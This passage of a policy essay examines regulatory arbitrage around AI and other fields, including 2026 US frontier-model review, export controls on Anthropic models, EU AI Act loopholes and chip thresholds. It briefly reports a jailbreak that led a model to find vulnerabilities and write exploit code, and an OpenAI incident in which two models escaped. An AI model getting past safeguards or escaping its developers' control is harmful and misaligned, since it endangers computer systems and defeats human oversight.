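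The most extreme AI-enabled actor would be a company that no human controls. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law already allows this. In his scheme, someone sets up a limited liability company, signs an agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then resigns as its only member. Unlike the program, the company is a legal person, so it can own property and sign contracts. Some states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, so Bayern suggested that two such companies could own each other. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept these arrangements.

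Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, developed this into an argument about jurisdiction shopping in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). A company can incorporate in a state where it does no business, and other states will generally apply that state's law to its internal affairs, including who may control it. It can also move its registration quickly. States compete for incorporations because of the fees, which fund a large part of Delaware's budget. They often do not know who controls the companies they register. If one state banned companies without human controllers, those companies could register in another state and continue doing business in the first. LoPucki concluded that this competition makes it practically impossible for any one government to regulate such companies. He expected them to prosper first in crime, because having no human controller who could be imprisoned would be a great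 advantage there.

The usual reply is that a company needs more than a registration. Incorporating in Delaware does not let it sell an unapproved drug in Ohio or run turbines without a permit in Mississippi. The company also needs a bank, and since 2018 American banks have generally had to identify a person who controls each company that opens an account. Its customers are subject to some government's laws, and a court can seize its servers or money wherever they are. One permissive state is not enough if the company needs banks, suppliers and landlords elsewhere.

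This reply is convincing for a company that makes drugs or drives cars, but less so for one that sells software, accepts cryptocurrency and rents computers under a borrowed name. Such a company relies on concealment, which is closer to evasion than to regulatory arbitrage. LoPucki's argument is a more serious problem for after-the-fact liability than for approval. The threat of damages or prison does little to deter a company with no owner, no employees and few assets, but a regulator can refuse it a permit without finding anyone to punish. Most AI-enabled actors will not need a company without an owner, because a human owner who follows a program's advice can use the same loopholes and open a bank account.

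### The same tools for lawmakers

A legislature could also search its own rules for loopholes before anyone else does. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, built a prototype for this purpose and tested it on a scheme that multinational companies used from about 2000 to 2020 to move licensing income through Ireland and the Netherlands to Bermuda.

The researchers translated selected tax and company laws into formal rules that a computer can apply. The program starts with an American company that owns a patent, and repeatedly adds subsidiaries or changes who owns and licenses the patent. It calculates the after-tax profit of each arrangement, then compares all arrangements that do business in the same four countries. These arrangements receive the same total amount from customers, so under well-designed tax laws they should keep roughly the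 same profit. Instead, when the researchers ranked the arrangements by profit, the profits fell in steep steps, a sign that some legal structures avoid taxes that others pay.

The program also counts how often each law reduces the tax. Two Dutch provisions appeared about 2.9 times per plan in the most profitable group and no more than 0.6 times in the others. Officials can use these counts to identify which laws to examine, without needing tax returns or prior suspicion of anyone.

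Turning such a finding into a better law is harder. Another program looked for a general description of the most profitable arrangements. About five in six of the arrangements that fitted its description were among the most profitable, but it missed about a third of those that were. (Fratrič and colleagues call the second result specificity, but their combined score makes sense only if it is the share of the most profitable arrangements that the program caught.) A ban based on that description would burden some companies that were not avoiding tax and miss some that were. The researchers therefore advise lawmakers to concentrate on the worst cases and to make the final decision themselves.

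The prototype has so far found only one scheme, which was already well known, and the researchers had chosen the laws it searched because they allowed that scheme. The main obstacle was translating law into code, which even the larger language models of early 2025 did not do well enough. This is a bigger problem for a legislature than for a company, because a company can search a few promising provisions and stop when it finds a gap, but a legislature that wants to be sure there are none must examine how all its laws interact with those of other countries.

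Scott Shapiro, a professor at Yale, compares finding legal loopholes to checking software. In *Posting Through the Singularity* (2026), he recalls how Microsoft caught faults that made Windows crash by using a model checker, a program that applies mathematical logic to code. He expects machines to find legal loopholes before lawyers do. *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, which summarises an interview with him, adds that he thinks people will inevitably use the same systems both to comply with the law and to exploit it. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a computer cannot check a law against a purpose that nobody has defined. Engineers can state that a program must never crash, but legislators often disagree about what a law is for.

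Researchers can try to give officials a head start. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 Shelter Check strategies to researchers at the Internal Revenue Service and published only five. Liu and colleagues suggest using their training method to test a proposed rule before it takes effect, with human experts checking the results. This would help most where officials do not know a gap exists. It would have made little difference to the bank conduits, because American regulators already knew about that gap.

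## Government review of frontier AI models

The American government's review of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, lets officials look for dangerous hacking abilities before outsiders can use the models. The review is voluntary, so companies have had little need to search its rules for loopholes. The rules are also so new that companies have had little time to do so.

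### Up to 30 days before release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the order that created the review, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which it chooses together with officials. This release is limited, so the public may have to wait longer. The order does not create an approval regime, because it gives nobody the power to block a model and rules out reading its review provisions as authority for mandatory licensing.

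An earlier draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days for government review. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the order could make the United States less competitive, the law firm Taft reports in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

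The order left the details to a framework that agencies would design with developers. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Two days later, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the still unpublished policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download.

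Open models, which are exempt from the review, are less capable than the best American models, and many come from Chinese developers who would be unlikely to volunteer for an American review. But the exemption also lets American developers avoid the review by publishing a model's weights, which is a form of category choice. Few would do so just to save 30 days, because a company that gives its model away can no longer charge much for access to it. The exemption would matter more if open models caught up, because nobody can recall weights once thousands of people have downloaded them.

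The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The paper suggests that federally funded research centres assess the models and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. One advantage of secrecy is that developers cannot easily adjust a model to score just below a threshold they do not know.

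### Eighteen days of export controls

The government soon used a different law to do what the order did not allow. On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for a small group of partners to use in defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the release.

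On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind, and Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) describes the result as a licensing regime. The administration imposed it on one company ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing.

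The government gave no details in its letter. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and Amazon and the government had the original report and could check the claim.

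On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports the conditions from a letter by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for present and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but rejects harmless requests more often.

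The episode shows how quickly a government can correct a problem after release. A warning reached officials within three days, and Anthropic withdrew the model almost as soon as they ordered it to. Merrell took nearly eight months to complete its recall of thalidomide. Anthropic could act faster because Fable 5 runs on computers that it and its cloud partners control, so users never hold a copy. An order can stop such a model in hours but would do little about an open model, which users can download and run themselves.

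The government acted quickly, but it may have corrected very little. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone who wanted the same help could get it from other models during the 18 days. Officials have not published evidence to the contrary. Axios notes that the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and without that evidence outsiders cannot judge how far the decision was based on technical grounds. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases. It still wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, through a statutory process with clear rules.

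The directive also made the voluntary review harder to refuse, because a company that had just seen the government shut down a competitor's product had good reason to accept a request. In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

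### Bills that would require approval

Several members of Congress want to give the government this power by statute. The strictest proposal, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A law could improve on the June directive by requiring officials to publish their criteria and explain their decisions. This would also make it easier to see whether a company had found a way around the law.

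The idea is older than the June order. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make developers above a certain computing threshold submit their models to government tests before selling them. In 2026 the proposals multiplied:

| Proposal | Main power for the government | Status |
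|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Mandatory testing before a model reaches the market | Proposed in 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency orders to suspend or restrict models (July version) | Introduced 23 July 2026, since revised |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency orders against AI that could cause catastrophic harm | Introduced July 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Blocking unsafe models | Draft, September 2026 |
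| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators inside companies, and blocking dangerous models | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Introduced by 4 December 2026 |

None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues consider serious (FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR) had become law by 4 December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed that bill as pending before House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House. Congress can move faster after a scandal, as it did over thalidomide, but it had already debated drug reform for years before that scandal.

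The proposals differ on whether states may go further. The September draft would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), while the three December proposals leave stronger state laws in place. Ride-hailing companies gained a lot when state legislatures overrode the cities, and AI developers have a similar reason to prefer a single federal rule, especially a light one. The administration is also adding requirements without waiting for Congress. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

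### What a laboratory could move

On 28 June, while the export controls were still in force, the Austrian government released a letter from its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, to the European Commission. Pröll asked the EU to explore the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*). He offered legal certainty, market access and capital.

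Nothing suggests that Anthropic accepted this invitation. Pröll did not explain how the move could happen and admitted that people would doubt it was possible, according to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). Anthropic did not immediately comment. Knudsen's Norwegian report, *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen* (2026), also questioned how realistic the idea was. Two days after the letter, Anthropic promised to give the American government earlier access to its models and to provide staff to help test them. By contrast, Uber loaded its cars onto a truck within days of an invitation from Arizona's governor in 2016.

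Some parts of an AI laboratory could move as easily as Uber's cars. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, fill one terabyte and could be sent to Vienna in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Engineers could move within months if they got visas and wanted to live there, and lawyers could set up an Austrian parent company in a similar time.

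American export law limits what such moves would achieve. Lutnick's letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), lists the transactions that no longer needed a licence, including exports, reexports (from one foreign country to another), transfers within a foreign country, and "deemed exports", which occur when someone in the United States gives a foreigner access to controlled technology. While the controls were in force, sending the weights to Vienna would have needed a licence, and so would sending them on to Berlin. The controls applied to the models themselves, so changing the company's legal seat would not have removed the requirement. Engineers who emigrated could not have taken controlled technical information with them either.

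A laboratory could instead train a new model in Europe, but it would need enormous amounts of chips, power and money. American law controls exports of advanced chips. Power takes a long time to secure even for a company in a hurry, and the turbines for xAI's permanent plant in Southaven were late. Renting existing European data centres would be quicker, but many of the largest belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which must follow American law and already sell access to Anthropic's models. Investors might finance a new start, but they would be paying to rebuild what the company already has. A complete move would probably take years, while the controls lasted 18 days and a review would take 30.

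This makes jurisdiction shopping a poor way for an established laboratory to avoid a short review. It might still appeal to a new company that has not yet chosen where to build, or to a large one deciding where to put its next data centre. Governments can compete to attract these projects without persuading any company to leave another country. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

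### How the EU reaches foreign companies

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based, and to foreign companies if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. Anthropic must therefore already follow EU rules to sell in Austria, and it would not escape regulation by moving there. The Act regulates market access, as the FDA's approval of drugs does, so a developer that moves its office or servers out of the EU gains little unless it also gives up its European customers.

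The EU AI Act requires approval only in a limited sense. The maker of a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, but usually does the assessment itself. The developer of a large general-purpose model can release it without permission but must document it. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also notify the Commission, evaluate and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Act let the Commission enforce them with fines from August 2026.

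*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines the forms that avoision, conduct in the grey area between legal avoidance and illegal evasion, might take under the EU AI Act. It cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. Fines for the worst violations reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. Avoision looks attractive because companies want to avoid the compliance costs without risking the fines for openly breaking the law.

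The taxonomy has three tiers. In the first, a company tries to stay outside the scope of the EU AI Act. For example, an AI system in New York might rank applicants for jobs in Paris, with an American recruiter reading the ranking before choosing whom to hire. The company could argue that the recruiter's decision, not the AI's output, affects Europeans. But people tend to rely too much on advice from AI, so the recruiter may add little protection. The argument is also legally weak, because the Act's preamble extends the Act to output that a foreign company intends for use in the EU.

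In the second tier, the company admits that its system is AI but claims an exemption. The Act exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research, without clearly excluding commercial research. A company could call its product development research and later use the results in products. Merrell used the exemption for investigational drugs in much the same way.

In the third tier, a developer accepts the Act but gets into a category with fewer duties. The Act presumes systemic risk if training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer might train a large model with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and use its answers to train a smaller one with 2 × 10²⁴. If it sold only the smaller model, and nobody counted the computing behind the larger one, the product would be at a fifth of the threshold while keeping much of the larger model's ability. The Act partly addresses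 this. Its preamble counts computing used to generate training data, and the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold.

Yew and colleagues present these strategies as hypotheses. They found little documented avoision under the Act, which was still new, and relied mostly on examples from other fields, such as Volkswagen's software for cheating on emissions tests. They note that courts had not yet interpreted the Act and might reject some of the strategies. A model trained like the one in SocioHack could presumably find more loopholes, but they would work only if courts accepted them.

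Withholding models from some markets is a better documented response. In 2024 Meta withheld the image-processing versions of its Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and wrote the exclusion into their licence. Its main complaint was about privacy law, so the case is better evidence of how a developer reacts to European rules in general than of how it reacts to the AI Act.

Companies can also gain time by getting the law postponed, a tactic missing from Yew and colleagues' taxonomy. Most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, after complaints from industry and delays in writing the technical standards, the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. A 16-month postponement helps every company in the field, including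 those unwilling to risk a creative legal argument.

### Comply, get around the rule or leave

*AI Regulation: Competition, Arbitrage and Regulatory Capture* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) treats regulatory arbitrage as part of a game between companies and governments. A government sets a rule, and a company can comply, get around it or leave the market. Other governments watch and adjust their own rules to protect their national interests.

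The company's part of the game comes down to a comparison of profits. Let V be its profit from the market before regulatory costs and C the cost of compliance. Let E be the cost of arranging a way around the rule, q the chance that regulators defeat it, and F what the company then loses. The three choices are worth

- comply: V − C
- get around the rule: V − E − qF
- leave: 0

Suppose that V is €100 million, E is €5 million and F is €200 million. The best choice then depends on the cost of compliance and the quality of enforcement:

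| Cost of compliance | Chance of defeat | Profit if it complies | Profit if it gets around the rule | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | 5% | €80 million | €85 million | Get around the rule |
| €20 million | 10% | €80 million | €75 million | Comply |
| €120 million | 10% | −€20 million | €75 million | Get around the rule |
| €120 million | 50% | −€20 million | −€5 million | Leave |

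Slightly better enforcement is enough to make a company follow a rule when compliance is cheap, but when compliance is expensive, better enforcement eventually drives the company out of the jurisdiction. Regulators who see many companies looking for ways around a rule should therefore ask whether compliance costs too much as well as whether enforcement is too weak.

Under an approval regime, C includes the profit a company loses while waiting for approval. That loss can be small for a drug that will sell for a decade and large for an AI model that competitors will overtake in three months. A 30-day review would use up a third of that model's time in the lead. The loss is smaller if competitors must wait as well, which is one reason developers object less to rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic asked for regulation "applied equally across frontier model developers" when it got Fable 5 back.

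Lancieri and colleagues argue that governments face a trade-off. If their rules differ, companies can exploit the differences or withdraw from the strictest markets, and the world market breaks up. Agreeing on common rules avoids this, but governments give up some freedom to favour their own industries. They expect countries with similar interests to form clubs and try to harmonise their rules, but they also expect strong pressures towards isolation. Examples of these pressures came in June 2026, when the US government cut foreigners off from an American model and Austria responded by trying to attract the model's maker.

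### Models that never leave the company

A developer can avoid pre-release review without moving abroad or making a legal argument, by keeping its model in-house. The American order counts its 30 days back from the date the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners. If the developer has no such plan, there is no date to count from, and it can use the model internally for as long as it likes.

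Internal use of a model can do a lot of harm or good. A laboratory's staff may run thousands of copies to write code, conduct experiments and help build the next model. If one of these copies breaks into another company's network, the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. The developer can also profit from an unreleased model. It could use the model to find software vulnerabilities or design drugs, then sell the results. Strict review of releases would make this more attractive, just as slow approval for selling medicines makes the exemption for research more valuable.

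A company can use a model internally without waiting for review, so B, the delay when going around the approval process, is zero in the condition for timely correction. Officials might spend all 30 days testing a model that the company has already used internally for half a year. Internal use is smaller in scale than a public release, so the review still offers some protection, but by then the model may have helped to train its successor.

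American politicians and campaigners noticed this gap in the summer of 2026. The *AI Kill Switch Act* was introduced days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident in which two of its models had escaped, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the July version of that act would let the commerce secretary restrict models even inside the companies that made them. A bill announced by Rep. Whitesides's office would have a government centre monitor how AI systems develop their successors. The bill responded to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for help building the tools to pace such development. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate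 for independent examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

Closing the gap with a rule triggered by training or internal use creates a new problem, because such a rule depends on where the laboratory is, and a laboratory outside the country might escape it. A rule triggered by release applies to any model that enters the country's market, even if the laboratory is abroad. The AI Act has the same difficulty. Its preamble largely excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

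Lawmakers could review internal use of models in the United States and require foreign developers to document their internal testing before selling to Americans. The FDA similarly accepts foreign trials only if it can inspect them. These rules would not cover a foreign laboratory that never sells in the United States. Today's leading developers could not easily avoid review this way, because most of their chips, power and staff are in the United States and would be slow to move.

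### The claim that rules drive development abroad

Technology companies often warn that strict rules will push AI development to other countries, and this warning can lead governments to loosen rules even if no company leaves. Concern about competitiveness delayed the June order, and by the time Trump signed it, the maximum review had shrunk from 90 days to 30. The shorter limit saved companies far more time than most could have gained by looking for a loophole.

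There is little evidence that AI companies actually leave jurisdictions over regulation. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later, after European officials criticised him, he wrote that the company had no plans to leave, and it has since expanded there. Meta withheld products from Europe, which changed where it offered them but not where it developed them. In June 2026 Anthropic faced a much harsher restriction than any 30-day review, and it stayed and negotiated. However, the controls lasted only 18 days, and the company might have decided differently if the shutdown had been long or repeated.

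In the essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Gilad Abiri disputes the reasoning behind the warning. He argues that governments are giving up safety rules for a lead in AI that will not last, noting that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He adds that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. He also argues that a race without safeguards makes every country less safe, including the winner, because dangerous abilities spread as quickly as useful ones.

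Abiri's argument against permanent deregulation is convincing, because a country that abolishes its safeguards bears the risk long after its lead has gone. The shortness of the lead helps his case less when a rule imposes a delay, since waiting 90 days could erase a company's whole lead if a competitor is only three months behind. Governments that believe the lead matters for security will care about losing even a temporary one. His argument therefore supports short reviews and agreements that make competitors wait too, but gives little support to a long review by one country acting alone.

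The companies' warning also combines two claims. The first, that rules will slow domestic companies and let foreign ones catch up, is plausible for a long delay. The second, that the companies will leave, is unlikely in the short run because moving chips, power and people is expensive. Moving clinical trials to Australia worked for drug companies because they could buy the service there and use the results at home. A frontier developer would first have to build most of its facilities abroad, and it would still face review if it wanted to sell to Americans.

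### What the review has achieved so far

A developer can save up to 30 days by declining the American review or releasing an open model. Because the framework was unpublished, outsiders could not tell how many developers had done so. Using a model internally saves more time because the developer does not have to wait at all. No public evidence connects any particular injury to a model that skipped the voluntary review, but this is weak reassurance because the government keeps its tests secret and companies disclose only some of their incidents. The clearest harm so far came from the export controls, which interrupted customers' work for 18 days to stop something that weaker models could apparently also do.

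Nobody knows yet how long regulators will take to catch up with these workarounds. Six months after the order, the exemption for open models was government policy and the review still did not cover internal use, although both gaps were publicly known by August. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect a year after the AI Act became law, and it is too early to know how many companies will find ways around them.

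The voluntary review is still in place and has grown stronger in practice. Anthropic has promised early access to its models, OpenAI has delayed a release on request, and the Commerce Department has shown that it can require a licence overnight. The formal approval requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended after 18 days, but Lutnick can reimpose it. The MONITOR Act would extend the requirement to other developers of advanced models.

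## What limits avoidance, and how long regulators take to close a gap

Anthropic stayed in the United States throughout the export controls of June 2026, and most companies in the other cases moved no more than they had to. Laws differ almost everywhere, so Pollman (2019) asks in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* why regulatory arbitrage is not more common. She starts with five constraints that Victor Fleischer, another law professor, described in 2010, and adds some of her own.

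### Why companies leave gaps unused

Fleischer's legal constraint consists mainly of anti-avoidance rules, which let an authority or court disregard an arrangement's form and apply the law to its substance. For example, a court may ask whether a deal would make sense without the tax saving. AI weakens this constraint only slightly. A model can write a plausible business reason for almost any deal, but a court can check whether the business exists, and the company's prompts might reveal its real motive.

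Transaction costs include finding a workaround, negotiating it with others and operating under a structure that suits the law better than the business. AI lowers the cost of advice. Suppose a workaround would save a company $500,000, but advice costs $400,000 and rearranging the business costs $300,000. The company would lose $200,000 by using the workaround, so it obeys the rule. If AI cuts the cost of advice to $40,000, the company gains $160,000 by avoiding the rule. But if it would also have to move a $20 million power plant, cheaper advice wouldn't change its decision. AI therefore matters most for workarounds that consist mainly of documents, such as tax schemes, and least for those that require moving facilities or patients.

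The professional constraint is that lawyers have reputations to protect, and the ethical one is that some people refuse to exploit a rule even when they legally can. Fleischer thought both had little effect in practice. AI probably weakens them further. A client whose lawyer refuses can ask an AI model instead, and an AI agent told to cut costs may avoid a rule without anyone at the company consciously deciding to.

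The political constraint affects companies that will need officials' goodwill later, for a merger or a licence. AI changes little for a large bank, which still needs that goodwill. Households and ten-person firms need it much less, and they gain the most from cheap advice.

Pollman adds public acceptance, which she calls "social license", as a limit on avoidance. She attributes Uber's loss of its London licence in 2017 partly to the public's loss of trust in the company after a series of scandals. This constraint works only if people can see what a company is doing, and it is probably stronger for companies that sell to consumers. Few people outside finance had heard of the banks' conduits before 2007, so public anger did little to restrain the banks. AI may weaken the constraint by spreading avoidance among thousands of users, each too small to attract press coverage.

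Her other main addition is that laws come in bundles. A company that moves for the sake of one law also gets the new place's other laws, workers, courts and customers. For Amazon, moving one research programme was much easier than moving the company. It announced a drone delivery service in 2013, when American test permits involved long waits, and moved its drone research to Canada and Britain. But when it chose sites for a second headquarters, it picked the New York and Washington areas, among the most expensive in the country, for their workers and connections. It later dropped New York after local opposition.

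Companies can sometimes change which country's laws apply to them without moving their staff. Facebook did this before the EU's new privacy law took effect in 2018, by changing its terms to make its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, responsible for the data of 1.5 billion users outside Europe. AI could make this possible more often, because a company whose software does most of the work needs fewer skilled people in one place. It will still need customers, electricity and courts that enforce its contracts.

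### Why a regulatory gap stays open

In an ordinary market, a price gap tends to disappear as people exploit it. If a good costs $1 in one place and $2 in another, traders buy it in the first and sell it in the second until the prices nearly meet. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that regulatory arbitrage does not have this effect.

In his example, a bank that holds a $100 share must also hold capital that costs it $1. It could instead buy a derivative, a contract that produces the same gains and losses as the share but requires capital costing only $0.50. The total cost is $101 for the share and $100.50 for the derivative. Trading may change the prices of both, but removing the difference in regulatory cost takes a political decision.

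A workaround can therefore stay profitable however many companies use it. Heavy use may attract officials' attention, but it also creates a group with money to spend on defending the gap, as Uber did by lobbying. Partnoy also sees some value in arbitrage as a signal of what a rule costs companies, since they pay to avoid it only if obeying it would cost more.

### Rules that cross borders

A government can limit avoidance by tying its rules to access to its customers or technology. The FDA accepts foreign trials only if it can inspect them, and the EU applies the AI Act to foreign companies that sell in Europe. American chip controls also cover some foreign-made chips if the factory uses American technology. Such rules work well while companies need the customers or the technology, but they also give other countries a reason to develop substitutes.

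Market-access rules mostly protect people in the market they cover. When Facebook changed its terms, its European users kept the protection of EU privacy law, but the other 1.5 billion users did not get it.

A company would gain nothing by moving if every country had the same rule. But as Partnoy notes, Riles objects that regulators are usually at least a step behind the markets. Banks' use of conduits to avoid the common rule in the 1988 Basel agreement supports her objection. Riles would instead make this kind of arbitrage more expensive by using the legal principles that decide which country's law applies to a cross-border deal.

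### Britain's early warning of tax schemes

Regulators can respond sooner if people who design workarounds have to report them. Since 2004 Britain has required the promoters of certain tax schemes to explain each new scheme to the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), usually within five days of offering it. Before that, the authority learned of most schemes from tax returns, which could arrive more than a year after people had started using them. HMRC gives each reported scheme a number, which users must put on their tax returns. Reporting a scheme does not affect whether it is legal.

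The National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance* (2012) counted 2,289 schemes that promoters had disclosed by March 2012. Devereux, Freedman and Vella (2012), in *The Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes Regime*, also give the number of disclosed schemes that led to changes in the law:

| Year | Schemes disclosed (April to March) | Schemes that led to a change in the law (June to May) |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 503 (from August) | – |
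| 2005–06 | 607 | 224 |
| 2006–07 | 346 | 177 |
| 2007–08 | 277 | 104 |
| 2008–09 | 130 | 40 |
| 2009–10 | 177 | 15 |
| 2010–11 | 118 | 9 |
| 2011–12 | 131 | – |

The fastest response took about a week. On 5 March 2012 HMRC received details of a scheme that used property businesses to create artificial losses. On 13 March ministers announced a change in the law, which Parliament later passed with effect from that day. In a slower case, HMRC learned in July 2007 of a scheme that paid employees through trusts and did not expect a tribunal hearing until 2013. Parliament can stop a scheme's future use quickly, but to collect tax from earlier users, HMRC usually has to prove that the scheme never worked. Until then, the users keep the money, although they owe interest if they lose.

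Closing one scheme often led promoters to design another. The number of tax returns reporting schemes that used partnerships to create losses rose from 337 to 2,169 in six years, while HMRC was already challenging such schemes. Some promoters also avoided the duty to disclose by obtaining a legal opinion that a scheme did not need reporting, which gave them a "reasonable excuse" even if HMRC disagreed. HMRC opened 365 enquiries into suspected failures to disclose from September 2007, but by 2012 it had obtained only 11 penalties, of £5,000 each.

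The fall in disclosures could mean less avoidance, less over-reporting by cautious advisers, or more concealment. Devereux and colleagues could not separate these, but later evidence suggests that the market shrank, though some concealment continues. A government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tax Avoidance* says that new disclosures have fallen by more than 95% since 2005–06, to about 30 a year or fewer. In 2012 HMRC believed that 50 to 100 promoters were active, and TaxWatch's *Is HMRC fighting the right fight on avoidance schemes?* gives a more recent figure of 20 to 30. According to Ross Martin, a British tax website, by September 2022 HMRC had used new powers to assign reference numbers to 19 schemes that it suspected promoters should have reported.

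AI could weaken this system by making promoters unnecessary. A taxpayer who develops a reportable scheme without a promoter must disclose it themselves, and the same would presumably apply to someone who got a scheme from a chatbot. But users have been less reliable than promoters. HMRC found that in 2007 up to 40% of users left the scheme's number off their returns.

### Chips just below the threshold

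The United States has also had to keep revising its controls on AI chips. Its export licences are a form of approval, because a company needs the Commerce Department's permission to ship a controlled chip to China. Chips above certain numerical thresholds need a licence, and Nvidia has designed chips to fall below them.

The US export rules of 7 October 2022 required a licence to sell China chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips. Regulators measured power by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processed. The rules covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. It performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. A month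 later Nvidia confirmed it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was just as powerful but needed no licence because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second.

On 17 October 2023 the department stopped using the speed of data exchange as a criterion and added lower thresholds for computing power, along with limits on computing power per unit of chip area. Chips scoring 2,400 or more could need a licence or prior notice to the government. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, scored 2,368 (148 × 16), just below that threshold. Distributors were taking orders for it by early February 2024. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too.

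Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips instead of buying them. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2023 that some were doing this through cloud companies. In October 2023 the Commerce Department asked for public comments on the problem. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule limiting chip exports to most countries, which would have restricted the supply to overseas data centres. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, two days before companies would have had to comply.

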